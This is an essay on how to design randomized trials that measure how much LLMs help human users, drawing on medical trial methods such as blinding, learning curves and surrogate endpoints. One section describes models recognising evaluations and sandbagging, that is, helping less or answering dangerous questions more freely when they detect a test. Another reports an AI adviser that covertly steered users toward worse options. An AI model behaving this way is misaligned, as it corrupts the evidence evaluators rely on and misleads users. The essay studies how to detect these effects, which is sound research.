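Anthropic's trial didn't stop the control group from using AI, so few people dropped out, but many in the control group used it. METR prohibited AI on half the tasks and lost some of the people and tasks that mattered most. Better designs need to reduce either AI use in the control group or the loss of people and tasks, without making the other worse.

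Higher pay can bring back missing people and tasks. In the model above, it removes the financial reason to keep a task out once the hourly rate reaches the value of the developer's time. It may not be enough for someone who hates working without AI. METR's first trial paid more and had less trouble with missing people and tasks, but the AI of the time was also much easier to give up. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly offering different rates to the people they invite. If the measured speed-up increased with pay, that would suggest the people and tasks still missing gain more than those already in the study.

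METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments. A developer who won't do half of their work without AI for several months might agree to work without it for two days. This would restore the comparison between working with and without AI, but only for work that fits into two days.

With fixed tasks, the researchers choose the work, so participants can't hold back the tasks on which AI would help most. The comparison then covers all the chosen tasks, provided that people finish them, but it still excludes anyone who refuses to join. METR has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but half of them would have to give up AI completely, so METR expects more of them to refuse to take part. The estimate would also be less precise.

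Refusal matters less in studies that last an afternoon, where the main worry is that people in the control group will cheat by using AI. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a patient in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. The practitioners suggested giving participants restricted Chromebooks or blocking AI sites on the network. In a supervised room without phones, this should restore the comparison almost completely for the people who turn up. It works much less well for people at home, who can pick up another device.

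Practitioners also proposed monitoring the control group for AI use and removing anyone who breaks the rules. Monitoring is useful, but removing people reintroduces the selection bias that random assignment is meant to prevent. In the invented trial, removing the 30 controls who used AI would lower the control group's pass rate from 40% to 23%. The apparent effect would rise to 29 points, although the true effect of use is 20. Researchers should keep these people in the main analysis and use the monitoring data to measure how much AI use differed between the groups.

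An amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty, serves the same purpose. Confessions are better used in the division than to identify data to exclude, which is the use the practitioners saw for them. But they have to be fairly complete. If only 15 of the 30 controls confess, the difference in use appears to be 75 points, and the estimated effect falls from 20 points to 16. Researchers could compare the confessions with screen recordings from a sample of participants to estimate how many people broke the rules without admitting it.

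Medical researchers can use a patient-preference design when people refuse random assignment. In its simplest form, patients with a strong preference get the treatment they want, and researchers randomly assign the others and follow everyone. Anthropic's trial resembled this in following the 248 existing users. The design shows how people with strong preferences differ from the rest, but not how they would have done under the other condition.

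A two-stage version can reveal more. The researchers first randomly divide everyone into two halves. People in one half choose their condition, and the computer assigns conditions to the other half. Suppose that in the assigned half, 52% pass with the assistant and 40% without it. In the half that chooses, 60% of the analysts take the assistant and 54% of them pass, while 46% of those who decline it pass. Because the halves are alike, about 60% of the assigned half would also have chosen the assistant. If x is the pass rate of such people without it, then

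40 = 0.6 × x + 0.4 × 46, so x = 36

The assistant therefore raises the pass rate of people who want it from 36% to 54%, a gain of 18 points. The same calculation gives a gain of only 3 points for people who would decline it. The difference between these gains directly measures selection on gains, assuming only that being allowed to choose doesn't itself change how well people work.

Even the two-stage design needs people who prefer AI to accept that they may have to work without it. No design can measure how someone performs without AI if they will never work without it, but researchers can record how much is missing. METR could ask developers to list every task they plan to do, including the ones they won't submit. If AI saved 10% on the submitted tasks and developers withheld 30% of the total, the average saving would be 7% if AI made no difference to the withheld tasks and 31% if it saved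 80% of the time on them. Reporting that range would show how much uncertainty the missing tasks create.

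## Blinding, expectations and self-reports

People's attitudes to AI affect who joins a study, as METR found, and can also change participants' results. Medical researchers guard against the second kind of problem by blinding, or keeping the people involved in a trial from knowing who received the treatment.

| Who doesn't know the groups | What this prevents in a drug trial | Is it possible if the controls have no AI? |
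|---|---|---|
| Participants | Feeling better because they expect to, or dropping out because they know they have the placebo | No |
| Providers, such as doctors | Giving one group extra care or changing its dose | Partly, for the staff who run the sessions |
| Assessors, who measure outcomes | Judging one group more generously | Usually, if they see only the finished work |
| Analysts | Choosing the analysis that favours the treatment | Yes |

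Blinding assessors has the best evidence behind it. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of how much blinding matters. In comparisons within 83 trials, treatments looked about 14% better, measured by odds ratios, when assessors knew the groups. If the graders in the invented trial had the same bias, a true effect of 8 percentage points would appear as the observed 12. The evidence on blinding patients was less certain. An uplift study therefore loses some protection against bias when its participants know their group, but it can still blind its graders, which seems to matter most.

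### Keeping graders and analysts blind

Graders may recognise AI-assisted work by its headings, its fluent style or a stray phrase copied from a chatbot. Researchers can put all the work into one format before grading, and they needn't tell graders that the study is about AI.

They can also check whether the blinding worked. *Self-management education for adults with poorly controlled epilepsy (SMILE (UK))* describes a trial in which assessors guess each participant's group at the end of the follow-up. Graders in an uplift study could do the same once the grades are final, but they can sometimes guess correctly from the grades alone. In the invented trial, a grader who assumed that every pass came from the treatment group and every fail from the control group would be right for 52 passes and 60 fails, or 56% of the time. Only a success rate well above that would suggest that the writing revealed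 the groups.

To blind analysts, researchers can copy a procedure from a trial of brain-oxygen monitoring in newborns. According to the *Detailed statistical analysis plan for the SafeBoosC III trial*, the statisticians see the groups only as A and B. The team writes two abstracts before anyone reveals the code, one assuming that A is the treatment group and one assuming that B is. In an uplift study, the analysts would also have to work without the chat logs at first, because only the treatment group has any.

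### What participants believe

Participants in an ordinary uplift study know whether they have access to AI. Someone who expects it to help may be more confident and persist longer, which psychologists call an expectancy effect. Expectations can also hurt performance, for example if a participant trusts the assistant so much that they don't check its answers.

Participants may also try to produce the result they think researchers want. The psychologist Martin Orne described this in 1962. He had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue, so he gave volunteers sheets of sums and told them to tear each completed sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They kept going for hours. Orne called the cues that participants use to infer what an experimenter hopes to find "demand characteristics". In an uplift study, these could include an enthusiastic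 tutorial or the logo of the company that makes the model.

Control participants who hoped to use AI may be disappointed and make less effort. Others may work harder to show that they don't need it. This is called the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who beat a steam drill.

Suppose the assistant itself raises the pass rate from 43% to 49%, a gain of 6 points. If enthusiasm raises the treatment group's rate by 3 points and disappointment lowers the control group's by 3, the measured rates are 52% and 40%, and the difference of 12 points is twice the assistant's effect. If the control group instead tries harder and gains 3 points, the rates are 52% and 46%, and the difference is the correct 6 points because the two biases cancel.

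### Experiments with sham AI

Researchers have measured the effect of expectations alone by telling people that an AI was helping them when there was none. In an early example, *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants solved word puzzles that an AI supposedly chose to suit them. They rated their performance more highly with the sham AI but made about as many errors as without it.

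Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, did find a difference in performance. Their participants identified letters that appeared for a twentieth of a second, once with a supposed AI switched on and once with it off. With it "on", they responded in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and got 90.07% right instead of 89.35%. Practice sped them up more, by 23 milliseconds in the second half. Participants estimated the AI's benefit at about 6 percentage points of accuracy. Even those who had read that the AI made people worse expected to do better with it.

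Expectations may not have caused the small gain. Only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, and the gain in speed didn't depend on whether they believed. But Kloft and colleagues asked about belief after revealing the deception, when some people may have been reluctant to admit they had been fooled. An online follow-up with 90 people confirmed the high expectations but didn't test performance.

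A newer experiment found no gain in performance. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse and sometimes told them it was AI-assisted. This raised the students' expected performance from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but their speed and accuracy hardly changed. Many students still called the mouse "smoother" or "faster".

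Recognising letters and clicking on targets require little persistence or strategy, so expectations could matter more in a task that takes a day. They also seem to matter more in conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an LLM tried to change people's opinions on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more than those who thought they were talking to a person.

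### Hiding which AI people have

People in a trial know whether they have a chatbot, but researchers comparing two models can give everyone a chatbot and hide which model it runs on. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) also varied what people believed about their model separately from which model they used. They randomly gave each of 162 people one of six GPT and Claude models, after showing them a page that described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one.

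The participants made an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms. Each step up in the model's real capability improved the quality of the work by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in its described capability improved quality by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Morabito and colleagues conclude that descriptions didn't affect quality, but their p-value of 0.276 implies a 95% interval from about −0.11 to +0.39, which includes effects nearly as large as that of a better model.

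Descriptions of the model did change how people worked. On the acronym task, people who thought their model was stronger than it was sent more and shorter messages, and their submissions stayed closer to the model's wording.

Researchers can also change a chatbot's behaviour without telling its users. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally in conversations with a randomly chosen group. Everyone saw the same interface. When too few people encountered the arguments, the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics for all the groups, so that these changes couldn't reveal who was in which group.

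The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single, openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 in another group. The open conversation was also a much stronger treatment, so this tenfold difference doesn't measure the effect of blinding. About 40% of people in the covert group never encountered the subject, and those who did usually saw only a short passage about it.

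The blinding wasn't perfect. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) or trying to persuade them (0.13), but these differences were much smaller than those for the open conversation (1.28 and 1.55). An uplift team could use the same method to test a new safety filter or a weaker model, with participants who have agreed to a study that doesn't reveal everything until the end, although they would soon notice a strict filter if it caused frequent refusals.

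### Bias or part of the effect?

Researchers disagree about whether to remove the effect of expectations. Paskov and colleagues say evaluators can treat expectations either as a source of error or as part of realistic AI use. Morabito and colleagues want evaluators to hide the model's identity or measure users' expectations whenever they rely on users' judgements.

Much of the disagreement goes away once researchers specify the estimand. Suppose a trial varies both the model and what people believe about it, as Morabito and colleagues did, with these pass rates:

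| | Told it is the old model | Told it is the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Has the old model | 44% | 46% |
| Has the new model | 50% | 54% |

The new model adds 6 or 8 points when beliefs stay the same. Those are the right figures for a claim about the model's capability, or for comparing studies whose participants had different expectations. But an employer who announces an upgrade changes both the model and what staff believe, so should expect a gain of 10 points. A criminal who switches to a model with a dangerous reputation also expects more from it, so a study of misuse shouldn't automatically remove the effect of expectations.

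Even someone who wants the 10-point figure has no reason to include reactions that occur only in a study, such as giving the answer the researcher seems to hope for or being disappointed about being assigned to the control group. Researchers can reduce these reactions by describing the AI neutrally, hiding the hypothesis and promising the control group access afterwards. They should also record what participants expected, because the gain from the announcement may shrink as a model's reputation changes.

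### Asking people how much AI helps

Blind grading is impossible when participants rate the AI's help themselves. In Morabito and colleagues' study, whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work did not.

People may even approve of an AI that makes their decisions worse. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral AI adviser or to one of two that secretly promoted worse options. In the financial decisions, the manipulative advisers increased the preference for worse options by up to 38 percentage points, yet 87% of one adviser's users and 79% of the other's called it helpful (figures from the published version, as given in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful*, 2026).

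Self-reports are still cheap to collect, and companies use them to track how much AI speeds up their own research. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said that AI made their work 3 times as fast. METR also asked about the value of the work, because people may use AI for things that would have taken a long time without it but don't matter much. For example, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI. Across three questions about value, the median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times as much value with AI as without it.

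On one of these questions, respondents also put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. If people always exaggerate by the same factor, the trend is more reliable than the levels. But respondents were recalling the 2025 figure a year later, and people impressed by today's tools may remember the old ones as worse than they were.

METR considers averages this high plausible but has several doubts about them:

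- Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.
- METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew how far people had overestimated AI in its early-2025 trial and gave more accurate answers, but they may have overcorrected.
- Seven people gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could see public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

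Respondents gave moderately consistent answers to different questions about value, but consistent answers can still be wrong. METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, but the question was hypothetical. In a future survey, METR might take AI away from some respondents for a month, to give people a reason to answer carefully.

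### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pill, an LLM responds to text, which may reveal that a study is under way. In its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR reported that models were showing more awareness of being tested, and developers have reported similar signs in newer models. METR has also published examples of behaviour that makes evaluations unreliable, including sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can. Most of this evidence comes from tests of models working alone. An uplift study may be harder to recognise because real participants write messier and more varied messages, although dozens of them may paste in the same task description.

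Suppose an assistant would raise users' scores by 12 points in ordinary use but raises them by only 4 when it detects that it is in a study. If it detects the study in half of its conversations, the measured uplift is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 points. This is correct for the study but underestimates the effect in ordinary use by 4 points. Random assignment doesn't remove the error, because everyone who uses the assistant in the trial uses it under study conditions. A study could also overestimate the effect, if a model answers dangerous questions more freely because it classifies the situation as unreal.

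Researchers can make a study harder for the model to recognise by using the normal interface and asking participants to describe the task in their own words. They can also add obvious signs of a test to the conversations of randomly chosen participants. If those participants do worse, the model's behaviour probably depends on whether it recognises a test. If they do equally well, either the signs don't matter or the model had recognised the study without them. Experts can read the transcripts for unusually poor advice, which participants may not notice.

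## Differences in users' skill with AI

Two people using the same model for the same task can get very different amounts of help from it, and the same person may get more help after a few months of practice. In this respect, LLM-based systems are more like operations than pills, because the result of an operation depends on the surgeon as well as the procedure, while it rarely matters who hands a patient a pill.

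### Learning curves

Surgeons improve as they repeat a new operation, usually quickly at first and then more slowly. *Assessment of learning curves in complex surgical interventions* (Papachristofi, Jenkins and Sharples, 2016) describes this learning curve by the surgeon's starting level, the speed of improvement, the final level and the number of operations needed to reach it. The study covered 727 operations to clear blocked arteries in the lungs, which three surgeons performed at the UK's national centre between 1997 and 2011. One surgeon's death rate levelled off by about the 25th operation and another's only after the 150th. The third surgeon's results improved but never levelled off, and he lost some skill during a break from operating. The fastest learner also had the most supervision, and a colleague chose the patients for his training operations, so talent may not explain the difference.

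Surgeons' learning curves make it hard to decide when to start a trial of a new operation. If researchers start too early, surgeons are still learning the operation and it looks worse than it is. If researchers wait too long, surgeons may have such strong opinions that they won't let chance decide which operation a patient gets. Requiring a fixed number of practice operations doesn't solve this, because surgeons learn at different speeds.

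The analysts in the invented trial could have a learning curve too. Suppose their pass rate after n tasks with the assistant is

pass rate = 60 − 16 × e^(−n/50) percent

and that 40% pass without it, however much practice the others have had.

| Earlier tasks with the assistant | Pass rate | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 4 points |
| 35 | 52% | 12 points |
| 150 | 59% | 19 points |
| Unlimited | 60% | 20 points |

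The trial's 12-point gain would then apply to analysts who had already done about 35 tasks with the assistant. Beginners gain only a third as much from it.

To measure an LLM user's learning curve, researchers would have the user do many tasks and grade every one. Surgical researchers often time operations instead, which is easier but can mislead, because a surgeon who speeds up may cause more complications. Counting an LLM user's prompts has the same weakness. An update to the LLM can also make some of a user's habits useless, a problem surgeons mostly don't face.

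### When users are ready for a trial

Surgical researchers have a framework for deciding when to run a trial, called IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment, Long-term study). As Richards, Cousins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation*, the randomized trial normally comes only once surgeons have stopped modifying the procedure. *Tailoring study design to each stage of surgical innovation* adds that the exploration stage should examine how surgeons learn. An LLM study could have similar stages:

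| Stage | In surgery | In an LLM study |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A surgeon tries the procedure on the first patients | A few people try the model on the task |
| Development | Surgeons refine the technique | Skilled users work out which prompts, tools and checks help |
| Exploration | Several hospitals use it, and researchers track learning | Typical users try it, and researchers measure how fast they improve |
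| Assessment | A randomized trial compares it with standard treatment | A randomized trial measures uplift |
| Long-term study | Registries follow patients | Researchers follow users after release |

IDEAL has had limited influence even in surgery. Richards and colleagues examined 48 studies that reported following it and found inconsistent and ambiguous descriptions of the procedure's stage. Ramirez, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) write that the framework also includes learning curves but does not explain how to measure them. Their paper, *Development of a core data set for describing, measuring and reporting*, sets out a plan to agree on what such studies should report.

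LLM researchers can't delay a trial until the technology settles, because by then the model they test would be obsolete. They can still copy the exploration stage by running a pilot that follows 20 typical users for a few weeks. This would show whether a one-afternoon trial tests people at the start of their learning curve. Some skills, such as checking an answer against another source, probably carry over from one model to the next, so researchers may not need a new pilot for every release.

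### Expertise-based trials

In an ordinary surgical trial, each surgeon performs both operations, which favours the one that most of them know better. Devereaux, Bhandari and colleagues (2005), in *Need for expertise based randomised controlled trials*, surveyed surgeons in a trial of two ways to nail a broken shin bone. In the year before joining, the median surgeon had performed 12 operations of one kind and 2 of the other, and 87% already believed that the familiar kind was better. Surgeons performed the familiar operation on 40 of the 498 patients randomly assigned to the less familiar one, but made the opposite switch for only 5 of 510.

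Devereaux and colleagues recommend an expertise-based trial instead, in which researchers randomly assign patients to surgeons who each perform only the operation they specialise in. In an LLM study, users correspond to surgeons and tasks to patients, so researchers would randomly assign each task either to someone who routinely works with AI or to someone who routinely works without it.

This design would help with METR's problem of developers refusing to work without AI, because it would never require them to. It would also avoid comparing a practised way of working with an unfamiliar one. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers had worked on their projects for years, but more than half had never used the AI code editor that most of them chose. A trial today could have the opposite bias if its participants are out of practice at working without AI.

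The drawback is that researchers randomly assign the tasks but not the people. Suppose AI specialists pass 60% of their tasks and the others pass 40%. If the AI specialists would have passed 48% after equal practice at working without AI, then 8 of the 20 points come from differences between the people in the two groups. To avoid this, researchers could take newcomers to a job, randomly assign them to learn it with or without AI, and compare the two groups some months later. Some medical researchers have done something similar. In *A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial*, Cook, Elders and colleagues (2015) found 43 expertise-based trials, including eight in which researchers had also randomly assigned the professionals to a treatment.

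These trials also tend to have too few professionals. The medians were 6 for one treatment and 5 for the other, and only two of the 43 trials accounted for the tendency of one professional's patients to have similar results. If analysts' pass rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and each group has five analysts, the standard error of the difference between groups is at least 15 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 9.5 points, however many tasks they do. Researchers also have to decide who counts as an expert. Only 12 of the 43 trials gave criteria for both treatments, and criteria would be harder to write for LLM users, who have no equivalent of a surgical qualification.

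### Ideal and ordinary conditions

Medical researchers distinguish explanatory trials, which test a treatment under ideal conditions, from pragmatic trials, which test it under ordinary ones. An explanatory trial of an operation uses only highly expert surgeons in the best settings, so it measures what the operation can achieve. A pragmatic trial includes any surgeon with basic competence, working as usual, to measure what patients can currently expect.

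People often confuse the corresponding questions about LLMs. Expert A, a practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, distinguished how well people do with AI now from how well they would do with the same model if they became much better at using AI over the next few years. Expert A said that people who care about safety often want the second answer from a study that gives the first. In the learning-curve example, a trial with beginners would correctly measure a gain of 4 points, but a developer who treated this as the most the assistant could ever add would underestimate that maximum by 16 points.

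In the post for METR about the Active Site trial, Luca Righetti similarly argues that such trials measure a model's capability combined with participants' ability to use it. Many participants may be slow to learn, and other companies may take months to build tools that make the model more useful.

An employer deciding whether to buy licences this year should rely mainly on a pragmatic trial, with staff at their current skill level. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs an explanatory trial, because it can't withdraw the model when users become more skilled. A developer that keeps control of its model can start with evidence about today's users and tighten the safeguards if later trials show more uplift.

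Even an explanatory trial doesn't set an upper limit on how much a model can help people, because nobody has years of practice with a new model and today's best users may not have found the best ways to use it. A forecast also has to allow for the control group getting better or worse at working without AI.

### Features that users leave unused

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. In the Active Site trial, LLM access didn't significantly raise the share of novices who completed a set of core laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that participants with LLMs in the trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose what has gone wrong in an experiment. They had all taken a four-hour course on using LLMs that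 covered image features.

There is only weak evidence that the trial would have found more uplift with more skilled users. Neither the number of images people uploaded nor how much they used the models predicted success at growing cells. The odds ratios were 0.95 for images (95% interval 0.59 to 1.52) and 1.39 for overall use (0.71 to 2.73). Both intervals are consistent with a real benefit, and people who ran into trouble may have asked for more help, which would hide that benefit. Righetti thinks more data is needed to know whether uploading images helps.

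Some failures were due to the models rather than to participants' skill in using them. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. This may be because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them, and better prompting may not make up for that.

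Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a skilled user the problems that participants got stuck on. If the skilled user gets a correct answer from the same model, the participants' lack of skill was the obstacle. The diagnosis experiment by Goh and colleagues came close to this test: GPT-4 alone, given the researchers' prompt, did far better than the physicians did with its help.

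### Finding out who gains most

Suppose half the analysts in the invented trial are beginners who gain 4 points from the assistant and half are skilled users who gain 20. The average gain is still 12 points, but an employer would want to know about the difference between the groups. The trial is much too small to detect it.

The average effect has a standard error of 7 points. Each subgroup contains half as many people, so the standard error of its effect is √2 times as large, about 10 points. The difference between the two effects combines both errors, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again:

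√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points

This standard error is twice the original 7. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need four times as many people, 800 instead of 200, to measure the difference as precisely as the average effect. With 200 people, they would detect the 16-point difference only about 21% of the time. If the difference were half as large as the average effect, they would need 16 times as many people to have the same chance of detecting it as they have of detecting the average effect.

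Many researchers check whether an effect is significant in one subgroup but not the other, instead of testing the difference between subgroups directly. The Active Site trial shows why this fails. Participants with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. This relationship was significant in the internet group (odds ratio 1.95, p = 0.020) but not in the LLM group (1.84, p = 0.075). Yet the two odds ratios are nearly identical, and a direct test found no sign that the LLMs' effect depended on reasoning ability (p = 0.90).

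Researchers also need to choose their subgroups before seeing the results. If they test ten unrelated traits that make no difference, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Researchers can also stratify the assignment, which means sorting people by AI skill and then randomly assigning them within each level, so that both groups get the same mix. With a simple lottery, about one trial in 15 would put at least 57 of the 100 skilled analysts in the same group. If skilled analysts' pass rate is 20 percentage points higher even without AI, a 57–43 split shifts the estimate by about 3 points. Stratifying prevents this, but comparing subgroups still requires a larger sample.

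### Evidence on AI literacy

The best evidence here that skill with AI matters comes from a trial with 673 German IT apprentices, who did work tasks with either ChatGPT or no internet. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues) reports that ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, depending on the task. The gains were generally larger among apprentices who rated their own AI literacy above the median, but they didn't vary systematically with earlier schooling. The difference came mainly from how well apprentices said they could use AI, not how well they said they understood the technology.

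*New Technologies and Productivity* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the trial's public registration, listed AI literacy as one of two main subgroup analyses before the trial began. The team is therefore unlikely to have found the pattern by searching through many traits. The public entry doesn't mention the finer comparison between using AI and understanding it, so that result deserves less confidence.

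A smaller experiment found a similar pattern. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned 179 students to study a technical subject, LLMs, for three days with either the free version of ChatGPT or other resources. ChatGPT raised test scores on average. Students who were good at prompting it and checking its answers gained most, while the least skilled gained little or did worse. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict the gains. However, because the subject was LLMs, students who were skilled at using ChatGPT may also have had more aptitude for the material.

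The Active Site trial, by contrast, found no significant difference by prior experience with LLMs (p = 0.12), but with 153 participants it could easily have missed a real one.

In both positive studies, participants rated their own skill, and neither study randomly assigned AI literacy. People who rate themselves highly may also differ from others in motivation or general ability. The results therefore help predict who will gain from AI, but they don't prove that teaching people to use it would raise their gains. A short practical test before participants are assigned to groups would measure skill better than self-ratings, though it would also give the control group some practice with AI.

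The choice of task can create a subgroup difference too. If strong participants already score 95% unaided, AI can add at most 5 points, and weaker participants will seem to benefit more. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment that used tasks tested in advance to avoid scores near the top or bottom of the scale.

### Training, screening and adjustment

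The practitioners in the RAND interviews suggested several ways to handle unequal skill, including training participants, recruiting only proficient ones and adjusting for skill in the analysis. These can all be useful, but they may change which users the result applies to.

If everyone takes a training course first, the trial measures uplift among people who have taken it. The Active Site team trained all participants before assigning them to groups, so the course can't explain a difference between the groups. But its four-hour course may be more preparation than an office worker gets and far less than a determined criminal would put in. There is some evidence that short courses change behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that school students who had attended an AI literacy workshop managed their use of an LLM better in a science task. However, the students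 were tested only two days later, and attendance depended on class timetables rather than random assignment.

If the researchers screen participants and admit only skilled analysts, they will find an uplift of 20 points. That is appropriate for an explanatory trial, but in a firm where only a fifth of the staff are skilled and the rest gain 4 points, the average uplift would be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 points.

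Researchers can include everyone and adjust for each person's skill, measured before assignment, to reduce noise in the estimate. This needn't change the population the estimate applies to. If they also estimate the effect at each level of skill, they can reweight the results to match a different population, such as the firm in the last example. Reweighting can't provide results for kinds of users the trial didn't include, such as highly practised ones. Researchers shouldn't adjust for skill that participants showed during the trial, such as the quality of their prompts, because access to the assistant may have changed it.

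Randomly assigning training, as well as access to AI, is a better way to measure how much skill matters. Suppose 40% of analysts pass without AI, 44% with the assistant, and 54% with the assistant after a two-week course in using it. The uplift is 4 points for analysts without the course and 14 for those who take it. A fourth group should take the course and then work without AI, in case the course also teaches people how to do the task. If 43% of that group pass, the assistant itself adds 11 points for trained analysts, and the other 3 come from what the course taught them about the task.

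## Choosing outcomes that stand for real capability

A trial with well-chosen participants and a fair comparison can still mislead if researchers measure the wrong thing. They can rarely measure what they care about most. An employer wants better decisions over a year but grades one report written in an afternoon. A government wants to know whether chatbots would help someone build a biological weapon, but no ethical study can let participants try. Both have to measure a substitute, and medical researchers have learned from experience that substitutes can be badly misleading.

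### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A surrogate endpoint is an easily measured outcome that researchers use in place of the one that matters. A trial of a blood-pressure drug may need thousands of patients and several years if researchers count strokes, but a few hundred patients and a few months may be enough if they measure blood pressure instead.

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Survivors with frequent irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors assumed the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by enrolling only patients whose irregular beats had responded to one of the drugs, then randomly assigning them to that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo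 (3.5%). The drugs reduced irregular beats, the surrogate outcome, but more than doubled the death rate, apparently because they could trigger fatal heart rhythms.

In 1989, the year of CAST's first results, the statistician Ross Prentice published a definition of a valid surrogate. Researchers usually check it with four criteria:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the true outcome.
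- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

Irregular heartbeats met every criterion except the last, because the drugs affected survival by a route that didn't show up in the count of irregular beats.

The same thing can happen with an LLM. Suppose that, without a chatbot, novices who score 40% on a written test about a laboratory task succeed at it 10% of the time, and those who score 80% succeed 30% of the time. A chatbot raises the average score from 40% to 80%, but partly by supplying answers that people copy without understanding, so only 15% of its users succeed in the laboratory. Based on the test scores, we would expect the success rate to rise by 20 percentage points, but it rises by only 5. Higher scorers may still do better in the laboratory, both among people with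 the chatbot and among those without it, so a strong correlation between scores and success wouldn't reveal the problem.

The last criterion is hard to check in a single trial. People who score 80% with a chatbot probably differ in ability from people who score 80% without one, so a comparison between them is no longer randomized. Medical statisticians therefore also check across many trials whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the true outcome.

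### Capability as a construct

Researchers can't measure the ability to do laboratory work directly, the way medical researchers can count deaths. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and anxiety, which they call constructs. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to validate a test when there is no definitive measure to compare it with. Researchers write down what their theory of the construct predicts about the test and other things they can observe, then check those predictions. If one fails, either the test or the theory needs to change.

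A test of laboratory ability should give experienced biologists higher scores than novices, and people who improve on the test should also get better at lab work. If a chatbot improves people's scores but not their lab work, the test doesn't measure laboratory ability in people who have a chatbot, even if it does in people who don't. Cronbach and Meehl argued that researchers validate a particular inference from a score, not the test itself.

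Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading AI safety evaluations with two questions from graduate school: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? In one example, researchers find less of a protein in treated cells and report that the treatment suppresses its production. The measurement is sound, but the claim goes beyond it because the cells could instead be breaking the protein down faster.

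### Benchmark scores as a surrogate for uplift

Developers have often used benchmark scores as a surrogate for what a model would do for its users. In a post for METR, Luca Righetti explains that until recently, companies could cite models doing worse than experts on biology benchmarks as evidence that the risk was low. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Companies could no longer rely on that evidence, but the result didn't show that the risk was high, because a model that answers such questions well may still be unable to get a novice through an experiment.

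Even a low score doesn't rule out that a model can help people. In Riedl and Weidmann's experiment, a small model did worse than people working alone, but people still gave better answers when they could talk to it.

Researchers can get closer to measuring real uplift by giving benchmark questions to people with and without a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet on several sets of computer-based biology tasks. The novices with LLMs did far better than the others and sometimes better than experts. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so a model's own score would have overstated what these users got from it.

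*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that the headline 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy was a rise from about 5% to 17%. It objects that the novices still got most answers wrong and that they never entered a laboratory. The first objection is weaker, because the same rise in success at a dangerous task could matter a great deal.

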